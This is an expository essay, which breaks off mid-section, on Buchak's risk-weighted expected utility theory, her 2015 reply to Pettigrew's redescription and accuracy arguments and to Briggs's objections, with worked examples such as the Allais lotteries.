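# Buchak's reply to Pettigrew and Briggs on risk-weighted expected utility

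## Risk-weighted expected utility and the 2015 exchange

Decision theory studies how to choose when one does not know how things will turn out. Its orthodox rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values one assigns to the option's possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that this rule is too strict. She held that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse possible results of a choice, in a way that no expected utility calculation can reproduce. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael (R. A.) Briggs each published a criticism in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in 2015, and Buchak replied to both in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015). She stood by her claims but granted that the criticisms reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

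An *act* is an option, such as taking a bet. A *state* is a way the world might turn out, and an *outcome* is what the act yields in that state. *Utility* is a number that measures how much a person values an outcome, and its unit is sometimes called a util. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief, measured as a probability.

### A coin flip, valued in two ways

Suppose someone can choose between £50 for certain and a fair coin flip that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. Many people would take the £50. Expected utility (EU) theorists explain this by saying that the second £50 is worth less to such people than the first. If nothing has utility 0, £50 has utility 50 and £100 has utility 80, the coin flip has an expected utility of 40, which is less than the 50 from the certain option.

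When the prizes are stated in utils, the choice is between 50 utils for certain and a coin flip for 100 or 0. By stipulation, the step from 50 to 100 is worth as much to this person as the step from 0 to 50, so diminishing value can no longer explain a preference for the sure 50. The flip also has an expected utility of 50, so an EU maximizer must be indifferent. EU theory can represent an attitude to risk only through the shape of the utility function, which the stipulation has already fixed. Buchak thinks that a preference for the sure 50 can still be reasonable. In his blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), Pettigrew agrees that it seems so.

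There is also a more empirical reason to doubt that utility curves alone can fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt cites a theorem, published by the economist Matthew Rabin in 2000, that strongly supports this doubt. Roughly, if someone's utility curve bends enough to make her refuse small favourable bets at every level of wealth, she must also refuse absurdly favourable large ones.

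Here is the orthodox formula. If an act *f* yields outcome $x_1$ in event $E_1$ (an event is a set of states), $x_2$ in event $E_2$ and so on, then

$$EU(f) = p(E_1)u(x_1) + p(E_2)u(x_2) + \dots + p(E_n)u(x_n)$$

where *p* gives the person's credences and *u* her utilities. To see what Buchak changes, it helps to rewrite the sum. Put the utilities in order from worst to best, $u_1$ to $u_n$. The person is certain to get at least $u_1$. With some probability she also gets the step up from $u_1$ to $u_2$, with some smaller probability the further step to $u_3$, and so on. Adding up the steps, each times the probability of getting at least that far, gives exactly the same total as before.

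Buchak keeps the steps and passes the probabilities through a further function, *r*. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of the act is

$$REU(f) = u_1 + r(P(\text{at least } u_2))(u_2 - u_1) + \dots + r(P(\text{at least } u_n))(u_n - u_{n-1})$$

The *risk function* *r* gives each probability a weight between 0 and 1. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to EU. If r(p) is less than p for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, as with r(p) = p², then improvements that the person is not certain to get count for less than their probability, and she is risk-averse.

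Buchak adopted two characters that Briggs had introduced to keep the theories apart: Eulalie, who maximizes EU, and Rhoda, who maximizes REU with r(p) = p². Eulalie values the coin flip at 50. For Rhoda, the worst outcome is 0 and there is a one-half chance of getting 100 instead, so she values the flip at 0 + (0.5)² × 100 = 25. She strictly prefers the sure 50 and would give up the flip for any sure amount above 25.

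Rhoda has the same credence in heads as Eulalie, 0.5, but she weighs the results differently when evaluating the bet, giving tails a weight of 0.75 and heads 0.25. If heads paid 0 and tails paid 100, the weights would swap. REU differs from EU because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the outcomes of that act as well as on its probability.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives an example with more outcomes. A man can keep a dull, stable job (utility 4) or join a start-up. The start-up may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or succeed amazingly (0.01, utility 7). The start-up therefore guarantees him 1 util, with a 0.8 chance of 3 more, a 0.3 chance of another 2, and a 0.01 chance of 1 more. Its EU is 4.01, slightly higher than the stable job's 4. With the same credences and utilities but r(p)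 = p², its value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, so he should keep the stable job. With r(p) = √p, a risk-seeking function, its value is about 4.88, so he should join the start-up.

In a note to *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak describes the formula as a generalization of John Quiggin's 1982 "anticipated utility" from objective to subjective probabilities. She also relates it to cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model of choice under risk, though her formula does not treat gains and losses separately as theirs does. Economists have mostly used such alternatives to EU theory to describe how people actually choose, but Buchak's theory is about how people may rationally choose, as Briggs (2015) pointed out in a review of *Risk and Rationality*. Saying that real people are often muddled therefore does not defend EU theory against hers.

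### The Allais choices

EU theorists can reject the utilities stipulated in the coin-flip example. They can say that if the person prefers the sure thing, the top prize must be worth less than 100 to her. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published a harder case, in which no reassignment of utilities makes the preferences fit EU theory.

In Briggs's version there are four lotteries, each with 100 equally likely tickets. The prizes are in utils:

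| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Rhoda's value | Eulalie's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| L2 | 0 | 2000 | 1000 | 990.1 | 1090 |
| L3 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 12.1 | 110 |
| L4 | 0 | 2000 | 0 | 20 | 200 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is certain, and L4 to L3 because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. Rhoda has the same preferences. To value L2, she starts with the worst outcome, 0, then adds the gain from 0 to 1000 (probability 0.99) and the gain from 1000 to 2000 (probability 0.10), weighting each by the square of its probability. This gives 0.9801 × 1000 + 0.01 × 1000 = 990.1, which is less than the 1000 she gets from L1. She values L3 at (0.11)² × 1000 = 12.1 and L4 at (0.10)² × 2000 = 20. Eulalie prefers L2 to L1 and L4 to L3.

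No other assignment of utilities would give an EU maximizer Rhoda's preferences. Suppose the utilities of getting nothing, the middle prize and the large prize are *a*, *b* and *c*. Tickets 12–100 contribute equally to L1 and L2, so an EU maximizer prefers L1 exactly when 0.11*b* is greater than 0.01*a* + 0.10*c*. Those tickets also contribute equally to L3 and L4, so an EU maximizer prefers L4 exactly when 0.11*b* is less than 0.01*a* + 0.10*c*, which is incompatible with the first condition.

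The same cancellation shows that Rhoda violates the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of his version of EU theory in 1954. Under this principle, a preference between two acts should depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ. L1 and L2 differ only on tickets 1–11, and so do L3 and L4. On those eleven tickets, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. Someone who follows the principle and prefers L1 to L2 must therefore prefer L3 to L4, but Rhoda prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3.

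Rhoda's reversal comes almost entirely from ticket 1. Moving from L1 to L2 loses her 1000 utils on that ticket and gains her an extra 1000 on each of the next ten. The gain adds (0.10)² × 1000 = 10 to the value of the act, and it adds the same 10 in the move from L3 to L4. In the first pair, the loss on ticket 1 lowers the probability of getting at least 1000 from 1 to 0.99, which reduces the value by 19.9. In the second pair, it lowers that probability from 0.11 to 0.10, which reduces the value by only 2.1. The same loss therefore matters to Rhoda more than nine times as much when she would otherwise be certain of getting at least 1000. For Eulalie, the loss subtracts 10 and the gain adds 100 in both pairs.

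Whether REU theory fits people's actual Allais choices this neatly has since been disputed. The table treats each prize as a final outcome with a fixed utility, but winning a large prize could lead to many different lives, some much better than others. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that REU theory applies only when the description of an act includes all these possibilities (the "grand world" setting), and that the common Allais preferences are hard to recover in that setting. Buchak had already offered two answers in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), but Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with each. None of this was at issue in the 2015 exchange, and Pettigrew's first post grants that a risk-averse risk function easily recovers the Allais preferences.

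### Buchak's two claims

In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues against what she calls the EU thesis, that people are rational if and only if they maximize expected utility. One of her two claims against it is that some reasonable preferences do not fit EU maximization, even if the theorist describes the outcomes more finely. She includes finer descriptions because an old defense of EU theory against the Allais paradox relies on them. On this defense, drawing ticket 1 in L2 yields nothing together with regret at having passed up a sure 1000, which is worse than nothing alone. L2 and L4 then no longer share an outcome on ticket 1, and the contradiction goes away. Buchak denies that any such redescription captures what people like Rhoda are doing.

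She also claims that the standard arguments for the EU thesis are too weak to establish it. Some rest on the claim that EU maximizers do better in the long run, some on the claim that each axiom is an obvious constraint on preference, and others on the claim that anyone who departs from EU will act inconsistently over time. On Buchak's theory, r(p) = p is a permissible risk function, so EU maximizers like Eulalie count as rational. Buchak only has to show that Rhoda is rational as well.

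Much of the argument on both sides depends on *representation theorems*, which connect preferences with numbers. Such a theorem starts from axioms that preferences might satisfy, typically including completeness (of any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitivity (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Savage's axioms also include the sure-thing principle. According to his theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if she were maximizing EU, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), compares the choice of zero point and unit to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

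Buchak proved a theorem of the same kind for REU from strictly weaker axioms. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximizing REU, with a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and a utility function with the same leeway as before. Buchak argues that each of the three corresponds to something recognizable in the person's preferences. Preferences about which events to bet on reveal the person's probabilities. The exchanges of one outcome for another that the person treats as equal, among acts that rank the events in the same order, reveal their utilities. The amount of compensation they need elsewhere in an act to make up for what happens in its best event reveals their risk function. The two theorems let the parties argue about axioms instead of formulas, and ask whether reason requires the sure-thing principle.

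Philosophers disagree about what the numbers in such a theorem represent. *Realists* about utility hold that utilities exist independently of preferences, perhaps as strengths of desire, so that preferences are only evidence of them. *Constructivists* hold that a person's preferences define her utilities, and that no further fact could make the numbers correct or incorrect, though a constructivist may still think that utilities defined this way are psychologically real. Buchak mostly stays neutral between these views in her reply.

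This difference affects how much each example can prove. A realist can accept the coin flip as described, with a person who values the second step as much as the first and still prefers the sure thing. A constructivist will ask what makes the steps equal in value, since the single preference described fits a curved utility function just as well. The Allais preferences are a bigger problem for her because no utility function over those prizes fits them, however one arrives at it. The EU theorist's main way of accommodating them is therefore redescription.

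### How the exchange arose

Pettigrew developed his criticism for a talk at an "Author Meets Critics" session on Buchak's book, held in April 2014 at the American Philosophical Association's Pacific meeting in San Diego. He rehearsed the talk in three posts on the blog M-Phi between February and April. The first explained Buchak's theory. In the second, *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014), he agreed with her about which preferences rationality allows but disagreed about how a person's inner attitudes ought to combine to produce them. The third, *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), contained an early version of his redescription argument. He expanded the talk into a full paper, *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), in which he tries to fit every preference that Buchak permits into the orthodox theory.

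Briggs reviewed the book in March 2015 and then wrote "Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle", which argues that Rhoda's preferences put her at a disadvantage. Pettigrew, by contrast, accepts Rhoda's choices and objects only to Buchak's account of them. Both papers and Buchak's reply appeared in volume 45, numbers 5–6, of the journal.

Buchak sorts the criticisms into four challenges, two from each critic:

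- **Redescription (Pettigrew).** Rhoda is an EU maximizer after all, once her attitude to risk goes into the utilities of more finely described outcomes.
- **Estimates (Pettigrew).** Rhoda's values for her acts, taken together, are further from the truth in every state than some EU maximizer's would be.
- **Choice over time (Briggs).** If Rhoda plans by predicting her own later choices, she can end up with less than another series of choices would have given her in every state.
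- **Simplification (Briggs).** Rhoda loses a convenient way of breaking a large decision into smaller ones.

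## Can a risk-averse person be redescribed as an expected utility maximizer?

If winning nothing with regret counts as a different outcome from simply winning nothing, Rhoda may be maximizing an expectation when she has the Allais preferences. Buchak uses "utility*" for the value of an outcome described in this much detail, and "utility" for the values in her own theory.

### Too little constraint or too much

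In her book, Buchak poses a dilemma for this strategy. The finest description treats each outcome as a pair of what the person gets and the act that produced it. Winning 100 from the coin flip is one pair, and getting 100 for certain is another. Two acts then never share an outcome, so the values of one act's outcomes don't constrain the values of another's.

Rhoda values the coin flip at 25, so its outcomes could have any two values that average 25. Winning could be worth 50 and losing 0, or winning −50 and losing 100, in which case she would rather lose. Her credences aren't fixed either. If winning is worth 20 and losing 70, one can claim that she is 90% confident of heads, since 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25. Buchak calls these the *proliferation problems*. Pettigrew acknowledges in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* that an observer who knew Rhoda's preference between two acts would learn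 nothing from it about the value of any other act's outcomes, and so could not predict her other choices.

Some philosophers are happy with this freedom. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, treats EU theory as a general account of how to pursue one's goals given one's information. Since the goals can be anything, he thinks any behaviour should fit the theory. On this view Rhoda is an EU maximizer, but so is everyone else, so the claim that rational people maximize EU no longer rules out any preferences.

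Others look for limits on redescription. John Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Buchak draws on James Dreier for a different rule, which is to distinguish them only if the person actually prefers one. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find that such rules give little guidance, because it is hard to establish whether someone facing the Allais lotteries really distinguishes two kinds of winning nothing.

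They also examine the feelings that redescribers usually appeal to. People feel regret when they compare a result with what another act would have yielded in the same state. L1 and L2 differ in the same way as L3 and L4 on every ticket, so the regrets are the same in both pairs, and a theory based on comparing acts state by state cannot produce the Allais preferences. People feel disappointment when they compare a result with what the same act would have yielded in other states. In Briggs's lotteries, the result of drawing ticket 1 is 1090 below the average for L2 but only 200 below the average for L4. A theory of disappointment can therefore produce the Allais preferences. But because it relies on comparing results across states, it violates the sure-thing principle, which the redescriber wanted to keep.

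Buchak considers a more mechanical redescription, in which an outcome's utility* depends on where the outcome falls in the act's ranking. Its utility* is the amount it contributes to the act's REU, divided by its probability. Multiplying each utility* by the outcome's probability and adding the results gives the REU, so expected utility* matches Rhoda's preferences by construction. Buchak calls this the *comonotonic individuation*, because acts that rank the events in the same order are called comonotonic.

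It breaks down when two outcomes are equally good. Take an act *h* with four outcomes:

| | Worst | First middle | Second middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Utility | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Multiplier, first middle outcome ranked lower | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Multiplier, second middle outcome ranked lower | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The two middle outcomes are equally good, so they can be listed in either order. Suppose the one with probability 0.2 comes first. The probability of getting that outcome or one later in the list is 0.7, and the probability of getting a later one is 0.5. With r(p) = p², its weight is 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24, and dividing by its probability gives a multiplier of 1.2. The other middle outcome gets (0.25 − 0.16)/0.1 = 0.9. If the order is reversed, the multipliers become 1.0 and 1.3 respectively. The utility* of the outcome with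 probability 0.2 is therefore 6 or 5, depending on which of the two is listed first.

### Pettigrew's repair

Each middle outcome gets a different weight in the two orders, but their combined weight is the same, at 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 in one order and 0.13 + 0.20 = 0.33 in the other. Buchak had pointed out in her book that this total is well defined, and Pettigrew bases his redescription on it.

He first merges outcomes of equal utility, so that *h* yields 3 with probability 0.3, 5 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.4. Its REU, written as steps up from the worst outcome, is

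$$3 + (0.7)^2 \times 2 + (0.4)^2 \times 1 = 4.14$$

He then regroups the sum so that each utility appears once:

$$(1 - 0.49) \times 3 + (0.49 - 0.16) \times 5 + 0.16 \times 6 = 4.14$$

The weights are 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16. Next he splits each weight into the outcome's probability and a multiplier:

$$0.3 \times 1.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1.1 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 6 = 4.14$$

Buchak attaches the multiplier to the probability, which gives a distorted weight on an ordinary utility. Pettigrew attaches it to the utility instead. The worst outcome of *h* then has a utility* of 1.7 × 3 = 5.1, each middle outcome has 5.5, and the best has 2.4. Using Rhoda's actual credences, the expected utility* of *h* is 4.14.

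In general, if outcome *x* of act *f* has utility u(x), then

$$u^*(x, f) = \frac{r(P(\text{at least } u(x))) - r(P(\text{more than } u(x)))}{P(\text{exactly } u(x))} \times u(x)$$

For an act that yields *x* in every state, the multiplier is 1, so utility* and utility coincide for sure things.

Pettigrew's Theorem 4 generalizes this. If a person's preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms, there is a unique probability function, and a utility* function of the form above for some risk function, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility*. The utility* function is unique except for the zero point and unit of the utilities of sure things. The theorem follows from Buchak's own, because expected utility* is REU with the terms regrouped. Pettigrew can therefore accept every preference that Buchak permits while still holding, for separate reasons, that an act's value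 should be an expectation.

His 2014 post also gives the multipliers a psychological reading. Rhoda values 3 utils from *h* more than a sure 3, because *h* gave her a chance of something better. She values 6 utils from *h* less than a sure 6, because she was lucky to get them. For a risk-seeking person with r(p) = √p, the multipliers run the other way, at about 0.54 for the worst outcome and 1.58 for the best. (The post gives the second figure as 2.5, but √0.4/0.4 is about 1.58.)

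Buchak raises another objection in her book, which consistency alone does not answer. She takes decision theory to be about choosing means to one's ends. Acts are the means and outcomes are the ends, so only outcomes should have utilities. An outcome-act pair mixes the two, and someone who assigns utilities to such pairs no longer seems to be reasoning from ends to means.

Pettigrew replies that people already care about how outcomes come about, and borrows an example from Bernard Williams. Someone must either kill one prisoner or let a firing squad shoot twelve, including that one. It is neither irrational nor immoral for her to think the prisoner's death worse if she causes it than if the squad does. To judge how bad it would be to kill him, she can start from how bad his death is when she doesn't cause it, and then adjust for having caused it. Pettigrew calls the starting point a *reference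 pair*. For a prize, the reference pair is that prize as the result of an act certain to yield it, so the value of £50 from a gamble is the value of a sure £50, adjusted for risk. Reference pairs thus take the place of ends, and Rhoda still reasons from them to the value of her acts.

Buchak might say that this applies only where morality is involved, but Pettigrew sees no reason why moral and non-moral cases should differ in this way. The analogy shows that caring about the act as well as the outcome can be reasonable, but it is less clear that Rhoda cares about her acts in this way. The person who fires the shot can explain that the death is worse because she caused it. Rhoda would need to explain why 3 utils from *h* are worth 1.7 times a sure 3. In her 2015 reply, Buchak does not return to the means-end objection, but she asks whether Pettigrew's numbers correspond to anything in Rhoda's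 preferences.

### An unstable order

Buchak had doubted that a consistent redescription could avoid the proliferation problems, but she grants that Pettigrew has found one. Her new objection is about the order of the values. The best outcome of *h*, 6 utils, has the lowest utility*, 2.4, and the worst has 5.1, yet someone who has chosen *h* and is waiting for the result presumably hopes for the 6. Buchak does not press this objection very hard, because the value of a pair may not reflect which outcome the person would rather have for certain. Nobody could offer Rhoda "6 utils from *h*" for certain, since an act certain to yield 6 would not be *h*.

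She thinks it more serious that the order is unstable. Utilities have no natural zero, so lowering all of them by the same amount should change nothing of substance. It leaves Rhoda's preferences among acts exactly as they were. But it rearranges the utility* values:

| Change to utilities | Utilities (worst, middle, best) | Utility* (worst, middle, best) | Highest utility* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | Middle |
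| Lowered by 3 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | Middle |
| Lowered by 5 | −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | Best |

The worst outcome goes from second place to last after the first change, and the best outcome goes from last to first after the second. This happens because utility* is a product. Lowering the utilities by 1 lowers the worst outcome's utility* by 1.7 but the best outcome's by only 0.4. Once the utilities have fallen by more than about 2.1, the best outcome has a higher utility* than the worst.

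Pettigrew's psychological reading is just as unstable. With the original numbers, Rhoda values the worst outcome more when it comes from *h* than when it is certain (5.1 against 3). If all the utilities are lowered by 5, she values it less (−3.4 against −2). The same problem arises in the Allais lotteries, where the multiplier for winning nothing is 1.99 in L2 and 1.1 in L4. If winning nothing has utility 0, its utility* is the same in both lotteries. If it has utility −100, winning nothing is worse in L2 than in L4, and if it has utility 100, it is better in L2. The regret story depends on this comparison, but the result changes with the arbitrary choice of zero point.

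How much this matters depends on what utility* represents. If there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks the pairs, Pettigrew's utility* cannot represent it. A constructivist may deny that there is such a fact, because Rhoda never chooses between pairs directly. Buchak replies that the constructivist must still admit that utility* doesn't correspond to any recognizable feature of Rhoda's preferences.

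The instability comes from Pettigrew's decision to multiply, though, and a redescriber could add instead. The following assignment is a test of Buchak's objection and comes from neither side of the exchange. Let the value of outcome *x* of act *f* be

$$u(x) + REU(f) - EU(f)$$

For *h*, REU is 4.14 and EU is 4.8, so each outcome's value is its utility minus 0.66. The values are 2.34, 4.34, 4.34 and 5.34, and their expectation is 4.14, as required. Lowering all utilities by 3 lowers both REU and EU by 3, so the gap stays at 0.66 and each value also falls by 3. Changing the unit of utility causes no problem either. Within an act, tied outcomes get equal values and better outcomes always get higher values than worse ones. Guaranteed outcomes keep their ordinary utilities.

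The assignment lowers Rhoda's utility by a fixed amount for risk, however things turn out. Similarly, Weirich (2016) argues in *Risk as a Consequence* that a broad evaluation of an option should count the option's risk among its consequences. According to Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Allais valued a gamble at its expected utility plus a term for its riskiness, which depended on the spread and skewness of the possible utilities.

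Buchak's ordering objection therefore defeats Pettigrew's formula but not redescription in general. But the flat charge creates a different problem for the redescriber, because it fits Rhoda's preferences exactly as well as Pettigrew's formula does while assigning different values to her outcomes. In the coin flip for 100 or 0, winning is worth 50 and losing 0 on Pettigrew's formula, while winning is worth 75 and losing −25 on the flat charge. On the flat charge, getting nothing is also worse in L4 (−180) than in L2 (−99.9), the opposite of what the regret explanation requires. Theorem 4 yields a unique utility* only because Pettigrew has stipulated the formula. Rhoda's preferences determine her credences but not how to divide the penalty for risk among an act's outcomes, so a milder form of the proliferation problem remains.

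### One attitude or two

Buchak's other complaint, that utility* is a "muddle" of two attitudes, also applies to the flat charge. In her theory, the utility function and the risk function each have a recognizable role in a person's preferences. Her encyclopedia entry illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who, for different reasons, both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee.

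This difference remains under Pettigrew's utility*. The first drinker values two sure cups hardly more than one, while the second values them twice as much as one and discounts them only when they come from a gamble. We can work out a person's utilities from how she values sure things, and her risk function from the multipliers. But having to separate the two attitudes again to understand the numbers rather supports Buchak's complaint.

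Utility* also depends on belief. If Rhoda learns that the coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, the utility* of winning 100 rises from 50 to 90, since 0.9²/0.9 × 100 = 90. She may not want the prize any more than before. Pettigrew can answer that she cares how sure she was of winning, and so now sees the win as a different kind of outcome. This answer treats her attitude to risk as one of her desires.

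Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, argue that an attitude to risk is a desire. Buchak holds that the risk function represents neither a belief nor a desire, since we try to make our beliefs fit the world and the world fit our desires. She says it measures how a person structures the possible realization of her aims. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine Bob, who values each dollar equally but would pay at most $3 for an even chance of $10. He would prefer a world in which he had a sure $5 to one in which he had the bet. By turning down some bets and hedging others, he tries to make the world fit his attitude to risk. They argue that this makes his attitude a desire by Buchak's own test.

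This shows that Bob's attitude to risk guides what he does. Buchak can reply that it would also guide him if it were just a way of pursuing his aims and not a further aim. She could accept that Bob wants to hold the safer option and still deny that he wants safety for its own sake.

Stefánsson and Bradley's proposal lets people value chances directly. Someone may value a one-half chance of $100 at less than half of what she gives the $100 itself. She still maximizes an expectation, but chances are among the things she cares about. Different acts can offer the same chances, so her desires about chances can carry over from one choice to another, which is an advantage over using outcome-act pairs. The proposal also allows a preference that REU theory cannot accommodate. Many people would pay more to bet on a coin they know to be fair than on one they know to have either two heads or two tails,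 though they are equally confident of heads in both cases. REU depends only on credences, utilities and the risk function, so it gives the two bets the same value. But without limits on how a person may value chances, almost any ranking of lotteries with known chances could express some desire about them, so Buchak's worry about too little constraint applies here too.

All these redescriptions imply that at least one of winning and losing the coin flip is worth less to Rhoda than the same result would be if it had been certain. She values the flip at 25 and has credence 0.5 in heads, so the redescribed values of winning and losing must add up to 50, whereas a sure 100 and a sure 0 add up to 100. Stefánsson and Bradley accept this implication and reject *Chance Neutrality*, the principle that once something has happened, its earlier chance of happening should not matter. In an earlier paper,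 they ask whether a lottery win becomes even better when the winner learns how tiny the chance was.

Some people may well care about such things, but on Buchak's theory Rhoda need not. Once she has the 100, she can value it exactly as much as a sure 100. She would still have preferred the sure 50 beforehand, because she gives extra weight to the worse result when she chooses. A constructivist will say that no preference among acts could show whether she is this sort of person or the sort Stefánsson and Bradley describe. A realist can allow that both sorts exist, in which case redescription is accurate only for the second.

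## Does risk-weighting give bad estimates of what acts are worth?

In his 2015 paper, Pettigrew also argues that the value of an act has to be an expectation, which is why he needs utility* to accommodate Rhoda's choices. He holds that a person should value an act at her best estimate of the utility it will produce, and prefer the act with the higher estimate. If she knew the state, she would prefer the act that yields more utility in it, and when she doesn't know, an estimate seems the natural substitute. On the same view, credences are estimates of truth values (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one).

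Pettigrew then uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti about a person's estimates of quantities whose values depend on the state. The error of a set of estimates in a state is the sum of the squared differences between the estimates and the true values. If no probability function has all the estimates as its expectations, some other set of estimates has less error in every state. If one does, no other set does at least as well in every state. When the quantities include both the truth values of the states and the utilities of the acts, that probability function has to match the person's credences, so her estimates for acts must be their expected utilities.

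This argument addresses realists about utility. An estimate can be close to or far from the truth only if there is a true utility to compare it with, and constructivists think there is no utility independent of a person's preferences.

### Two bets on a coin

Buchak illustrates the argument with three acts. A bet on heads pays 100 utils on heads and 0 on tails, a bet on tails pays the reverse, and not betting yields 50 either way. As with the earlier coin flip, Eulalie values each bet at 50 and Rhoda values it at 25. If the coin lands heads, their errors are as follows:

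| | True value | Eulalie's estimate | Her squared error | Rhoda's estimate | Her squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 100 | 50 | 2500 | 25 | 5625 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 50 | 2500 | 25 | 625 |
| No bet | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| "The coin lands heads" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "The coin lands tails" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 5000.5 | | 6250.5 |

If the coin lands tails, the two bets swap places and the totals stay the same. Rhoda's estimates are therefore further from the truth in both states.

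To see why, we can plot a person's values for the two bets as a point on a graph. The true values are at (100, 0) or (0, 100), and every pair of expected utilities lies on the straight line between those points. Rhoda's pair, (25, 25), is off the line, and the nearest point on it is Eulalie's (50, 50). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from Rhoda's point to Eulalie's reduces the squared distance from each end of the line by the square of the distance moved, which is 25² + 25² = 1250. This is the difference between the two totals. De Finetti's theorem extends this reasoning to any number of states and quantities.

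Buchak points out that Eulalie's estimates dominate Rhoda's only when taken as a whole. If the coin lands tails, Rhoda's estimate of 25 for the bet on heads is closer to the truth than Eulalie's 50. Rhoda also does not choose a dominated act. She declines to bet and gets 50, and neither bet pays more than 50 in both states.

Buchak also notes that the set of estimates that dominates Rhoda's won't always keep her credences. If the bet on tails is not on offer, Rhoda's estimates are closer to the truth than Eulalie's when the coin lands tails, so Eulalie's no longer dominate hers. Another set still does, but it values the bet on heads at about 25 and reduces the total error by only 0.125 in each state. To adopt it, Rhoda would also have to lower her credence in heads to about 0.25, even though she thinks the coin is fair. Pettigrew could answer that the existence of a dominating set shows that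 Rhoda's estimates are flawed, even if adopting that set is not the right way to fix them. Buchak leaves that question open.

### Which errors matter

The result depends on squaring the errors, or on using a measure that behaves similarly. If we add up the sizes of the errors instead, Eulalie's total is 50 + 50 = 100 and Rhoda's is 75 + 25 = 100, in either state, and no other pair of estimates beats Rhoda's in both states.

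We have good reason to distrust this simpler measure, because it gives people an incentive to be more certain than their evidence allows. Someone who is 60% confident of rain would minimize her expected error by raising her credence to 1. Squared error gives her no such incentive. But this defence of squaring relies on comparing errors by their expected size, and Buchak disputes, among other things, whether expectations are the right way to compare uncertain prospects.

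Buchak replies that Rhoda cares more about correctly estimating the worse result of a bet because she gives that result more weight. Being off by 25 instead of 50 when the true value is 0 matters more to her than being off by 50 instead of 75 when the true value is 100. She will therefore reject any measure that treats errors in the two cases alike.

The result reverses if the measure of error matches Rhoda's weighting, though neither side gives this calculation. Rhoda gives losing a bet on the coin three times the weight of winning it, so this measure counts squared errors three times as much when the true value is 0. Whichever way the coin lands, Eulalie's total error for the two bets is then 2500 + 3 × 2500 = 10,000 and Rhoda's is 5625 + 3 × 625 = 7500, so Rhoda's estimates dominate Eulalie's.

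So Pettigrew's measure favours expected utility theory, while Rhoda's favours risk-weighted expected utility theory. Pettigrew's seems the better measure of accuracy, since the distance from 25 to 100 doesn't depend on whether 100 would be good news. Rhoda's measure also takes its weights from her risk function, so it can't provide independent support for that function. If the value of an act is an estimate, I think Pettigrew has the stronger case.

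Buchak's other reply is that the EU or REU of an act is not an estimate of how well the act will turn out. She wants decision theory to rank acts as means to one's aims. On her view, an act's EU or REU assesses how good the act is, compared with the alternatives, at potentially realizing some of those aims. Accurate estimates don't guarantee a good ranking even in simple cases. If two acts are really worth 50 and 52, estimates of 51.5 and 51 are much more accurate than estimates of 40 and 42, but only the second pair puts the acts in the right order.

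On this reply, Rhoda can agree with Eulalie about the estimates. She can estimate that a bet on heads will yield 50, and de Finetti's theorem then gives her no reason to change her estimate. She still prefers not to bet, because an estimate of 50 doesn't show that the bet might yield nothing. Pettigrew's argument now depends on his premise that preferences should follow estimates, and someone who thinks the spread of possible results matters in its own right has no reason to accept it.

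Buchak concedes that her position has a drawback. If REU theory is right, we can't interpret a person who assigns values to acts as trying to estimate the acts' utilities accurately, unless accuracy depends on how a value ranks among the others. EU theory allows a simpler view, in which credences and the values of acts are both estimates judged by the same standard.

### Would Rhoda choose her own way of choosing?

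Pettigrew later looked for a test that doesn't require a measure Rhoda can reject. In *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022), he imagines someone using a decision theory to decide how to make her future decisions. The theory is *self-recommending* if, by its own formula, no other way of choosing is better for her than following it, and *self-undermining* otherwise.

In his example, Rhoda will face one of two decision problems and thinks each equally likely. Whichever she faces, there are two equally likely states:

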